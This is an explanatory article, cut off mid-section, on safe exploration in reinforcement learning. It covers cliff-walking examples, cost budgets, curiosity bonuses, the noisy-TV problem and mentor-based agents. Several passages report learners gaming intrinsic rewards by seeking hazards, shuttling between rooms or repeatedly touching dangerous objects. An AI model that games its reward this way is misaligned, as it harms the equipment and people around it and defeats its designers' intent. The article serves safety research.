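# Safe exploration in learning systems, from training to deployment

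## Why learning systems explore, and how exploring does harm

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error while keeping the harm from its trials within a stated limit. The limit must hold during learning as well as afterward. The problem arises because the system must sometimes act without knowing what the result will be, and some of those actions cause harm.

Most research on safe exploration belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its actions instead of from worked examples. For a delivery drone, the *state* is its position, speed and battery charge, and the wind around it. An *action* is something the drone does, such as speeding up one rotor, and its *policy* is the rule that picks the action from what the drone observes. After each action the drone receives a number, the *reward*, which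 is high when parcels arrive quickly. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward over a flight. Designers can also keep a second score, the *cost*, which counts harm, such as one unit for every collision. In many learning systems, designers instead subtract points from the reward when something breaks.

The drone can work out from the reward how good its action was, but not whether another action would have been better. It has to try the other action to find out. Exploration means choosing an action for what the system may learn from it, even though another action looks better. The alternative, exploitation, means choosing the action that looks best so far.

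A learner that only exploits, always taking the option with the best record so far, tends to get stuck on an inferior one. In a test from the field's standard textbook, such a learner faced 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten options of unknown value and 1,000 choices to make. It settled on the best option in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of the best option were disappointing and it never went back. Its reward levelled off at about 1 per choice, when about 1.55 was possible.

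The simplest fix is to act at random now and then. A learner following the epsilon-greedy rule takes the best-looking action most of the time but, with a small probability called epsilon, picks any action with equal chance. With epsilon at 10%, the learner in the same test usually found the best option. But it could choose that option at most 91% of the time, because it chose deliberately only 90% of the time and the random pick landed on the best option another 1%. The other 9% of its choices went to worse options because it never stopped exploring.

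In that test, a bad pick loses a few points. The rule works the same way when a bad pick wrecks a machine, because nothing in it refers to danger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

### The walker on the cliff

The same textbook illustrates this with a small example. A walker must cross a grid from a start square in the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The walker loses one point for every move. If it steps onto a cliff square, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves, going up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal.

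Suppose the walker has already learned this route but still acts at random one time in ten. A random move is equally likely to go in any of four directions, so beside each cliff square the chance of stepping over the edge is 0.1 × 1/4, or 2.5%. The chance of passing all ten squares safely is 0.975^10, or about 0.78, so roughly 22% of walks end in a fall, if one ignores slips to the side. A fallen walker starts again, so there are nearly 290 falls for every thousand arrivals at the goal. More practice does not help, because the walker already knows the best path and the falls come from exploring.

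The textbook sets two learning methods on this grid, and they settle on different routes. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every square s and move a: the total reward to expect after making that move there. After each move, which brings some reward r and leads to a new square s′, both nudge the estimate towards a target. They differ only in the target:

- Q-learning uses r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the value of the *best* move available from the new square.
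- Sarsa uses r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the move the walker *will actually make* next, random or not.

Q-learning therefore rates each square as if the walker would never slip again. Without slips, the best path runs along the edge, so Q-learning learns to walk there. Sarsa's estimates include the slips. Along the edge, the walker loses 100 points on one move in forty, an average of more than 20 points per crossing, while staying one row further away adds two moves, so Sarsa learns to go through the upper part of the grid. It collects more reward during learning than Q-learning does, even though Q-learning's path would be better without slips.

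Sarsa stays away from the edge only because its own random moves could carry it over. If the designer gradually lowers the rate of random moves to zero, Sarsa moves back to the edge too. It isn't safe during training either, because both methods learn about the cliff by falling off it.

### A penalty is not a limit

The 100-point penalty is meant to keep the walker off the cliff, and by the end of training it mostly does. As a safety measure, it has two faults.

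One is timing, because the walker gets the penalty only after the fall, so the first fall comes without warning. A table like the one above makes this worse. Each square has its own entry, so a fall from the third square doesn't change the estimate for the fourth, and learning about all ten drops takes at least ten falls. Programmers also commonly fill the table with zeros at the start. Every real move loses at least a point, so an untried step over the edge has a higher estimate than a tried step along it, and early on the walker chooses to step over.

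The other fault of a penalty is that a learner will accept it if the reward is large enough. Falls along the edge lose the walker about 30 points per arrival, counting the wasted moves. If someone later adds a bonus of 50 points for trips along the edge row, the highest-scoring policy is to take the bonus and accept the falls. Nobody decided that nearly 290 falls per thousand trips were acceptable; the rate followed from the relative sizes of the bonus and the penalty. The designer could raise the penalty, but would have to guess how far, and guess again whenever the rewards changed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to folding reward and cost into one weighted score, because the weights need tuning and even then the sum does not guarantee that the limit holds. For these reasons, most of the field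 now uses the second running score, with its own ceiling, in the form of a cost budget.

More elaborate exploration doesn't remove the danger either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of practical research problems on accidents in machine learning, points out that some methods treat whatever they have not tried as promising, without trying to avoid danger. Methods that stick to one exploratory plan over many steps may be more dangerous than random ones. In the grid, a walker three rows above the cliff needs a run of unlucky random moves to fall, whereas one following a plan to explore the cliff gets there in three steps. Rewards for novelty can produce such plans.

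The paper gives an example of a safer way to explore. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. Much of the research on safe exploration is about how learning systems can get this kind of knowledge.

### Mistakes that can and cannot be repaired

A walker that falls in the cliff grid loses its points and returns to the start undamaged. Mistakes in a video game are similarly recoverable. Outside such settings, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes, a bad action may destroy the learner or leave it in a state it cannot get out of. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors have a maximum torque. Exceeding that torque even once can permanently damage the hardware.

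An irreparable mistake, in this sense, is an action after which no later action can restore what was lost. It can be as ordinary as a wheeled robot rolling into a ditch that it cannot get out of without help.

The distinction matters because the classical theory of reinforcement learning leaves out irreparable mistakes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) traces this to an assumption called ergodicity, that a suitable policy can eventually get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, a mistake can only delay the learner. The best-known guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa also require the learner to keep trying every action in every state forever. On the grid, a learner can meet this requirement, although it has to keep stepping off the cliff and taking the penalty. If a single fall were final, no learner could meet it,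 and the guarantees would not apply. Theorists have had to develop different proofs for such environments, and the resulting guarantees are weaker.

### During learning, or afterwards

Harm done while a system learns is also distinct from harm done by the policy it ends up with. With the random moves switched off, Q-learning's finished policy walks along the edge and reaches the goal every time without falling. Someone who inspected only that policy would see no sign of the falls that happened during learning.

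García and Fernández's survey, one of the two texts from which work on safe exploration largely derives, deliberately leaves open whether safety constraints apply during learning, deployment or both. It defines safe reinforcement learning as learning that maximises expected reward where it is important to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Its example of a risky task is a 2009 competition in flying a simulated helicopter. The organisers scored entries on performance after the learning phase, so crashes during learning did not count directly. The winning entry nevertheless started from neural networks that copied the flying of error-free teachers, and García and Fernández argue that such methods become particularly interesting with real flying robots, which have to learn in the air.

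They sorted the literature into two groups. Some methods change what the learner tries to maximise, for instance by having it prefer the policy with the least bad worst case. Others keep the goal but change how the learner explores, by giving it initial knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or by using a measure of risk to guide it. They acknowledge that the groups overlap, since a learner with a different goal will also explore differently.

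*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came a year later and listed safe exploration among its problems, calling it arguably the most studied of them. It added a concern about scale. Engineers at the time often wrote safeguards by hand. For example, a helicopter that came too near the ground would drop its learned policy and run a fixed routine to gain height. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but the paper argued that nobody could list everything that might go wrong for a system running a power grid.

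By 2026 the definition had become stricter. Kushwaha and colleagues state the goal as maximising reward while satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment", so the constraints must hold in both phases. Most published methods do not meet this requirement.

### Three questions for any method

Methods for safe exploration work in such different ways that they are hard to compare directly. It is easier to compare what each method requires its designers to know beforehand, when its safety limit holds, and how reliably it holds.

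A limit can hold in roughly three ways: on average, with high probability, or always. Kushwaha and colleagues call a ceiling on expected total cost the standard formulation, but a limit on the average is the weakest of the three. If the limit is an average of one unit of damage per flight, a drone that scrapes its casing on every flight, doing one unit of damage each time, meets it. So does a drone that flies 99 times without a scratch and does 100 units of damage on the hundredth flight. Judging by the average can also favor a policy with a much worse worst outcome. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which one policy earns 311 points on average but 44 at worst, while another earns 310 both on average and at worst (the averages leave out a small term common to both).

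A limit on probability rules out the rare disaster more directly, but its effect depends on whether it applies to each walk or to the whole of learning. A limit of 1% on the chance of a fall in each walk still allows a chance above 99% of at least one fall over 500 walks, a normal length of training for the cliff grid. That may be acceptable when the harm can be repaired, but when it can't, the limit has to cover the whole of learning.

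The strictest safety requirement is that the walker never falls, and epsilon-greedy cannot guarantee this. Its random moves can go in any direction from any square, so enough of them in a row can take the walker over the cliff from anywhere on the grid. Ruling out falls entirely requires changing the exploration rule itself. However, too much caution also causes problems. Heger also devised a version of Q-learning that keeps the worst result so far for each action. According to García and Fernández, when Gaskett tried it on a cliff world with an element of chance, the result was extreme pessimism.

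The published record is thinnest on *when the limit holds*. Wachi and colleagues tabulate representative methods and mark which have a proof of safety during training and which have one only for the final policy. They list 18 algorithms that learn by acting in their environment under a budget for average cost. One has a proof that covers training, five have a proof for the final policy only, and twelve have no proof. A method without a proof may do little harm in practice, but nobody can guarantee that. By contrast, of the eight methods in the table that keep cost under a fixed ceiling at every step, seven have a proof that covers training.

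*What the designers must know beforehand* explains much of that reversal, since strict guarantees generally require strong prior knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists several forms this knowledge can take. The designers may know a region where even the worst action does only bounded harm, such as the air high enough above the ground that someone can still rescue a quadcopter. They may have a model of the surroundings and a trusted policy that can pull the machine out of a dive, so they can let the learner dive as long as there is time to pull out. They may have a simulator, recordings of an expert, or a person to ask, though a person may answer too slowly or face too many questions. The cliff walker had none of these and started with a table of zeros, so it learned about the cliff only by falling.

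## Curiosity as a reward, and how to keep it in proportion

The cliff walker loses a point on every move, so it learns something from each one. Many tasks give much less feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that became the standard test of exploration, even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards, past deadly obstacles. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a learner acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the room once every few million.

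Random moves rarely reach a distant goal because the chance of success shrinks with every extra step. If a goal lies 20 moves away, with four options at each move and only one route, a random walker reaches it about once in a trillion tries. Until it succeeds, it has no reward to learn from, so practice doesn't improve its chances.

The usual remedy is to reward the learner for exploring. At each step, the program computes a number called the intrinsic reward, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or information gained. Researchers often call this curiosity. The learner then maximises task reward + β × intrinsic reward, where the designer chooses the weight β.

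### Four ways to compute the bonus

The simplest bonus uses *visit counts*. On the nth visit to a state, the learner receives b/√n, where b sets the size of the bonus. With b = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second, 0.58 on the third and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the learner still has to find out about that state.

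Counting visits works poorly when states are pictures, because a game screen rarely repeats exactly and nearly every count stays at zero. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They trained a model to estimate each screen's probability from the screens seen so far, and measured how much that estimate rises after seeing the screen once more. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 2% to 3% gives about 2, so the screen is treated as nearly new, while a rise from 2% to 2.01% gives about 196. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, their learner got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most published learners had averaged close to zero.

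To compute a bonus based on *prediction error*, the learner trains an extra network to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. Its reward is the squared difference between the prediction and what it then observes. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained learners on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. The best version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a nine-room maze with one reward at the far end, a learner without the curiosity bonus never found the goal, while learners with it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

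Those results may make curiosity look more useful than it is. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers tend to put new things along the route to success, so a learner that seeks novelty often ends up winning too. In a few games, such as *Atlantis*, the curious learner did worse than random play.

*Random network distillation* trains one network to predict the output of another. The target network has random settings that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second network is trained to reproduce those numbers on the observations the learner has met. The intrinsic reward is the squared gap between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues reached an average of 8,152 points with this bonus and 2,497 without it. An average human scores 4,753.

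The bonus may not be the only reason for the random-network study's results. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, without the other techniques used in that study. Epsilon-greedy exploration still did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but pseudo-counts, an older bonus, did as well as the newer ones.

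A fourth bonus measures *disagreement among several learned models*. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train five models to predict the next observation. Each starts from different random settings and trains on a different sample of the learner's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions. Where the learner has plenty of data, their predictions are similar and the bonus is small. The formula doesn't include the actual outcome, so the learner can compute the bonus before it acts.

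### The noisy television

Suppose a learner maximises a reward equal to the squared error of its network's predictions. It can flip a coin, and the network has to predict 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so every flip earns a reward of 0.25, however long the learner goes on. Once everything else has become predictable, the learner will keep flipping the coin.

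Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen of static that nobody can predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in some runs the agent still learned to reach the goal given enough time.

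The noisy-television problem can also arise from randomness in a game's controls. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learner with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the learner's last action at random, so at the doorway the learner could never predict which room its next step would leave it in, and it kept earning the bonus. It averaged 400 points, far below the 2,497 that Burda and colleagues got without a curiosity bonus.

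Prediction error comes from both model uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and chance, which it can't. Disagreement between models separates the two fairly well. Given enough flips, all five models predict 0.5 for the coin, so their variance drops to zero even though each prediction is still wrong. Random network distillation also avoids rewarding the flip itself, because the target network always gives the same output for the same picture. However, it may need a lot of data. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) lists it among methods that filter out noise so slowly that noise dominates early exploration.

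Hou and colleagues reward *improvement* in prediction, an idea that goes back to Schmidhuber. One network predicts observations. Another estimates how large the first network's error was before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. The two errors are equal for a coin flip, so the reward is zero. Hou and colleagues prove, for a simple kind of noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They report wider exploration in a noisy maze and higher scores in noisy Atari games than with earlier methods. They still describe the noisy-TV problem as open.

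Other recent work aims at the same separation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a bonus should fade to zero once the learner understands its surroundings, because a lasting bonus changes the task and can bias the final policy. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes a reward that increases with model uncertainty and includes a penalty for noise. It drops the penalty where a noisy state soon leads to something the learner can learn.

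A learner can maximize an intrinsic reward perfectly and still learn less than it could. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the learner makes an irreversible choice between inspection and play. Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays dark. Play doesn't reveal this, and the display keeps showing random digits and colors whose odds the learner already knows. The learner can hear the alarm in both modes, so inspection teaches it strictly more. Yet a reward for surprising observations always favors play, and so does a visit-count bonus in runs of 64 steps or more.

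Viteri and colleagues find that some information-gain rewards fail too. But they also prove that, for learners that start with a finite list of possible worlds and rule none of them out, total information gain always gives a higher reward to strictly better exploration, provided later gains count as much as earlier ones. Their comparison covers only what the learner finds out, not any harm it does along the way.

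### Why novelty leads to hazards

A curiosity bonus that ignored noise perfectly would still draw a learner to danger, because hazards are real features of the world that it can learn about. Learners seldom visit hazards, so visit counts are low, predictions are poor, and different models predict different outcomes, each of which can raise the bonus.

With b = 1, the visit-count bonus for a hundredth visit to a familiar state is 0.1. Suppose the learner can instead enter a hazard that carries a penalty of 0.5 each time. The first entry gives a net reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.21, both more than 0.1. A third would give only 0.08, so the learner stays away after two entries.

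This is temporary, because the familiar state's bonus keeps shrinking too. After 167 visits to that state, its next bonus falls just below the value of a third entry, and the learner goes back into the hazard. A fourth entry would be worth nothing, so it stops at three. In general, a learner with only these two options keeps returning while b/√n exceeds the cost c, which allows just under (b/c)² entries. With a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would enter 99 times. Doubling b roughly quadruples the number of entries.

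A larger penalty reduces the number of repeat visits. As on the cliff, though, even a penalty of 1,000 comes too late to prevent the first visit, unless something similar has already happened to the learner. A bonus that fades faster doesn't prevent the first visit either. With b/n in place of b/√n, the second visit is worth nothing, so the learner enters only once. But Bellemare and colleagues note that, according to earlier theoretical work, learners explore too little to guarantee near-optimal learning when bonuses fade this fast.

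Burda and colleagues found that once their learner had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such states are rare in the learner's experience because they are hard to reach. In one recorded game, the bonus rose sharply when the learner narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

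Burda and colleagues' best exploration method also removed a reason for the learner to avoid dying. If intrinsic reward stops at "game over", a learner that dies loses all the novelty it might have found later. They argued that this could make a learner too cautious, so they counted future intrinsic reward across games, and the learner found more rooms.

In the study of 54 environments, which also ignored the end of a game, curious learners did tend to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death sent them back to the start, which was so familiar that it earned little curiosity reward. A physical robot can't count on this protection, because breaking an arm doesn't return it to a familiar start. Operating with a broken arm may instead be very novel, and so earn a high curiosity reward.

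The same concern applies to disagreement bonuses. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses one to train a model for autonomous driving, so that the driving policy gathers data where the model's predictions are least certain. This is sensible in a simulator. On a public road, a model trained on few near-collisions would probably make uncertain predictions about them, and the bonus would reward the car for having more.

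### Holding curiosity to the task

Researchers who try to restrain curiosity have mostly worried about distraction, not danger. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) report that a learner with curiosity does far better than one without it in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but far worse in *James Bond*. A designer who doesn't know which kind of task lies ahead can't choose the right weight β for the curiosity reward beforehand, and the best weight may change during training.

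One solution requires the curious policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained for task reward alone. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so the method estimates it by training two policies in alternation. One maximises task reward, while the other, the curious policy, maximises (1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward. The method raises α when the curious policy earns less task reward than the other policy, which reduces the relative weight of curiosity, and lowers α when it earns more.

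Chen and colleagues' method matched the better of the two ordinary learners in both games, and they report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. MIT CSAIL's plain-language account, *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity*, describes the method as raising curiosity when the task gives little feedback and suppressing it when feedback is plentiful.

*CIM* (Constrained Intrinsic Motivation; Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) also restricts what counts as novel. A simulated humanoid robot's state has 376 numbers, and most new combinations of them are useless contortions. If the task is to reach a distant place, the designer can limit the bonus to the robot's position on the ground, which takes two numbers. An adjustable weight then balances this narrower curiosity against task reward. Zheng and colleagues report that CIM performed much better than earlier methods, with less experience, on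 several simulated control tasks with rare rewards.

Neither method limits harm. Chen and colleagues' constraint protects the task score, so it accounts for harm only if the designer has already subtracted a penalty for harm from that score, and the size of that penalty is hard to choose. The constraint also leaves the learner most curious where task feedback is scarce, and those places aren't necessarily safe. Narrowing curiosity to position may spare a robot some pointless contortions by removing the bonus for them, but it doesn't prohibit them, and the robot still gets the full bonus for entering an unvisited ditch on the way to the goal.

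### Gentle manipulation

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with harm directly by combining curiosity with a penalty on impact. They wanted a robot hand to learn without wearing itself out or breaking what it touched. They considered fixed limits before choosing the penalty. A cap on motor torque has to allow for the hardest moment of a task, such as hammering a nail, and the robot can then use that much force at any time. A cap on total force requires knowing in advance how much the task needs.

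They defined impact as the *increase* in force from one time step to the next, so a gradual push gets a smaller penalty than a blow. The penalty for an impact of m newtons is m × (1 − a), where a = 1/(1 + e^(2(m − 2))) expresses how acceptable the impact is. The penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton, 1 for 2 newtons, and almost 5 for 5 newtons.

The simulated hand earned a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force. With task reward alone, it learned quickly but hit the block hard. When the researchers added only the penalty, the hand stopped touching anything. It had incurred the penalty before earning any reward, so it learned to avoid contact and could not do the task.

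Ordinary curiosity, a reward for surprising movements, didn't solve this. Without the penalty, the hand's largest impacts in each trial were between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty reduced these to between 0 and 5 newtons, but the hand then mostly explored its own finger positions and never learned to press the block.

Rewarding curiosity about the penalty itself worked. An additional set of networks predicted how large the penalty would be, and the hand earned a bonus when they predicted badly. The bonus applied only when there was an impact and shrank as the penalty grew, which encouraged the hand to explore with light touches rather than hard blows. With this bonus, the hand learned the task as fast as it had without any penalty, and it pressed gently.

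Huang and colleagues then used a "fragile" block that broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Learners with task reward alone broke it a few times and then stopped touching it. Those with the penalty and the matching curiosity learned to press it. A real robot hand showed the same pattern over 25,000 training steps, with three runs for each method. These are simple tasks with a single block, and it is unclear how far the approach extends to harder ones.

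Even this hand has no upper limit on the harm it can do. Huang and colleagues intend the robot to accept harder impacts when the task reward is higher. In their test of exploration without a task, the largest impacts still reached 5 newtons, well above what would break the fragile block. The networks that predict the penalty also have to learn from impacts, which is tolerable when the robot is touching a foam block but less so when it is touching a patient's arm.

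Curiosity can find rewards that random moves would almost never reach, and it needs very little prior knowledge, which also makes it weak as a safety measure. When a learner's predictions of an action's effects are uncertain, its predictions of harm usually are too, so a bonus for model uncertainty sends it where its predictions of harm are least reliable. Changing β or the penalty affects how often the learner returns, but to prevent the first hard blow to the fragile block, the designer has to supply the 3-newton limit beforehand, along with a way to stop the hand before it exceeds that limit.

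## Mistakes that cannot be repaired, and asking for help

A designer who sets a 3-newton limit beforehand already knows what would go wrong. Suppose instead that nobody knows, and a learner must go through one of two unlabelled doors. Behind one it earns a reward of 1 in every later round, behind the other it earns nothing, and neither door opens from the inside.

There are two possible worlds, one with the good door on the left and one with it on the right. Until the learner goes through a door, it observes exactly the same things in both, so its chance p of choosing the left door is the same in both. It fails with probability p if the good door is on the right and 1 − p if it is on the left. One of these probabilities is at least 50%, so in one world the learner fails at least half the time. A better learning rule doesn't help, because nothing the learner observes before it chooses shows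 which door is good.

The learner would do no better if it could also stay in the corridor for a reward of 0.3 a round. Staying there is safe, but the learner then never finds the door with a reward of 1. It can be sure of surviving or of finding out which door is best, but not both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the version without a corridor the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

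### Why ordinary guarantees assume that mistakes can be repaired

Learning theorists usually measure success by regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. In the two-door example, a learner that chooses wrongly loses 999 points over 1,000 rounds and 9,999 over 10,000, so its average regret stays close to 1 however long it continues.

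To prove guarantees, theorists assume that the learner can make up for any mistake. Some return the learner to the start after each episode, so that a ruinous choice spoils only that episode and the learner can choose correctly in all the others. Others assume ergodicity, which rules out states the learner can't escape. A less obvious approach compares the learner only with the best it could still do from its present position. By this measure, a learner trapped where every action earns the same poor reward is performing perfectly.

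### Destroyed or incapacitated

Even that last standard, lenient as it sounds, is demanding enough to ruin a learner, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Their theorem concerns the *value* of a policy, which is the average reward an agent following it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the best value available from its present position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. This must hold in every environment that a computer program could simulate. The weak version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

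The theorem also assumes that no way of acting in the real environment leads to almost maximal reward for ever, though the environment may still give the maximum reward now and then. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under it, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than some fixed chance.

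The main step of the proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a factory robot keeps finding itself beside a red button, presses it four times and then never again. Suppose also that a second factory is identical until the fifth press, after which every reward is maximal for ever. A program that can simulate the real factory needs only a small addition to simulate the second, so the robot has to approach optimal performance there too. Because it never makes the fifth press, the robot has the same experiences and acts the same way in both factories. Whenever it stands beside the button in the second factory, the best available value is 1, but by the No Heaven assumption its own policy's value stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the claim that the robot is asymptotically optimal. The robot must therefore press the button infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues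 extend the argument to plans of any length, one step at a time.

Destruction then follows for the same reason that a 1% risk on each walk along the cliff makes a fall almost certain over 500 walks. If the robot keeps getting the opportunity to carry out a plan that might destroy it, it will do so repeatedly, and its chance of surviving falls towards zero. It escapes destruction only if the opportunities stop, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually also destroy itself. They point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm.

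The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may continue to occur, but not in a steady share of the agent's time.

The theorem sets no limit on how long any of this takes, and it could take longer than a particular robot's working life. It also applies only to agents that have to succeed in every computable environment. An agent that is allowed to rule some out can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out 50% sure that the date will never come. With rewards discounted by 10% a step, one try at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so trying is worthwhile. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the date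 will never come. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent gives up for good. If the date does come after that, the agent will keep missing the larger reward, which asymptotic optimality rules out.

### Letting someone else explore

In a forum post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concluded, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He argued that a person or some other trusted party should explore instead. The paper compares this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

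One commenter asked why we shouldn't just replace asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality, where the agent maximizes expected reward given its initial beliefs. Cohen replied that Bayesian optimality rules out very little, because almost any policy is optimal for some initial beliefs. A Bayesian agent may balance learning and safety better, but nothing ensures that it gets the balance right, so he would give it a parent too.

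Another commenter objected that the theorem covers universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, while people can do well without preparing for that. Cohen accepted the example but said that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The objection does limit what the theorem shows, because a robot whose designers can rule out the imaginary factory has no reason to keep pressing the button. But somebody has to supply that knowledge, and the example of the two doors shows that a single choice can be ruinous without any.

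Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves its exploring to a mentor. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it eventually has little left to learn, and the chance of handing over falls to zero. In the long run, its policy performs at least as well as the mentor's.

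They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that, once entered, deducted 30 points at every step forever. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

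Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its other behaviour has no safety guarantee. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong about an untried action, it may take that action and enter a trap.

### Pessimism about what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that remaining danger by having the agent plan for the worst. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, say 95%. Then it picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

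To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would collect in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever every option has a worst-case reward of zero.

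The safety proof reverses the trick with the red button. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until someone opens the valve, then predicts zero reward forever. While the valve stays shut, any evidence against this doom model counts equally against the true model. If β is high enough, the doom model stays on the agent's list, so the worst-case reward for opening the valve is zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

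Nobody has to tell the agent about the valve, because the same argument works for any event simple enough for the agent's models to detect, including failures that no designer thought of. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event, through an action the mentor did not choose, is at most (1 − β) divided by the doom model's initial probability. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero.

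The formula also shows that this may take a lot of pessimism. If the agent initially gives the doom model a probability of one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which in practice could raise the initial probability of the true world and improve the bound. They also say the agent is practical to compute only when its set of models is very simple.

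The proof applies to anything that has never happened, good or bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids harmless novelties. It can still improve on its mentor by choosing the better of the mentor's usual actions more often. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

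### When the chances multiply

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner does not keep beliefs about whole worlds. The payoff for a round is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of these payoffs.

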